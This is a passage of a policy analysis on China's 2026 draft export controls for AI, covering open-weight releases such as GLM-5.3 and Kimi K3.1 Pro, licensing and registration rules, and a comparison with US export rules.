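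The ministry has not said whether a model with a restrictive licence like K3's would count as open source. It is also unclear how officials would classify a general model that is very good at hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that the proposal to control AI hacking tools came when anyone could already download GLM-5.3. That model would stay outside the controls because its weights are public. If officials decided that its successor was a tool for generating malicious code, Z.ai could not publish it.

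The Chinese government presents the revision as routine. A spokesperson said that it did not target any country, and Cui Fan, a professor of trade, told Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the United States, the EU and Japan also control technology exports. That is a fair point, but the Chinese draft and the American rules restrict different activities. In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export, although its regulations do not restrict published files. The Chinese draft would require a licence to publish a restricted model but would not restrict online access to it.

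If Beijing later made those licences hard to get, foreign customers who wanted the newest Chinese models would have to use them through Chinese companies' services, which would make them more dependent than they are now and require them to send their data to China. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written in October, Vivek Chilukuri describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and considers what it means for countries that want control over their own AI. Such countries can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they would be unwise to count on getting the next generation for free.

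The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. They must state the recipient, the country and the expected value of the deal on the registration form, which suggests that it was designed for private contracts, since a developer posting weights on Hugging Face could not name the recipients. The draft has not stopped open releases so far, as Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration rule was in force.
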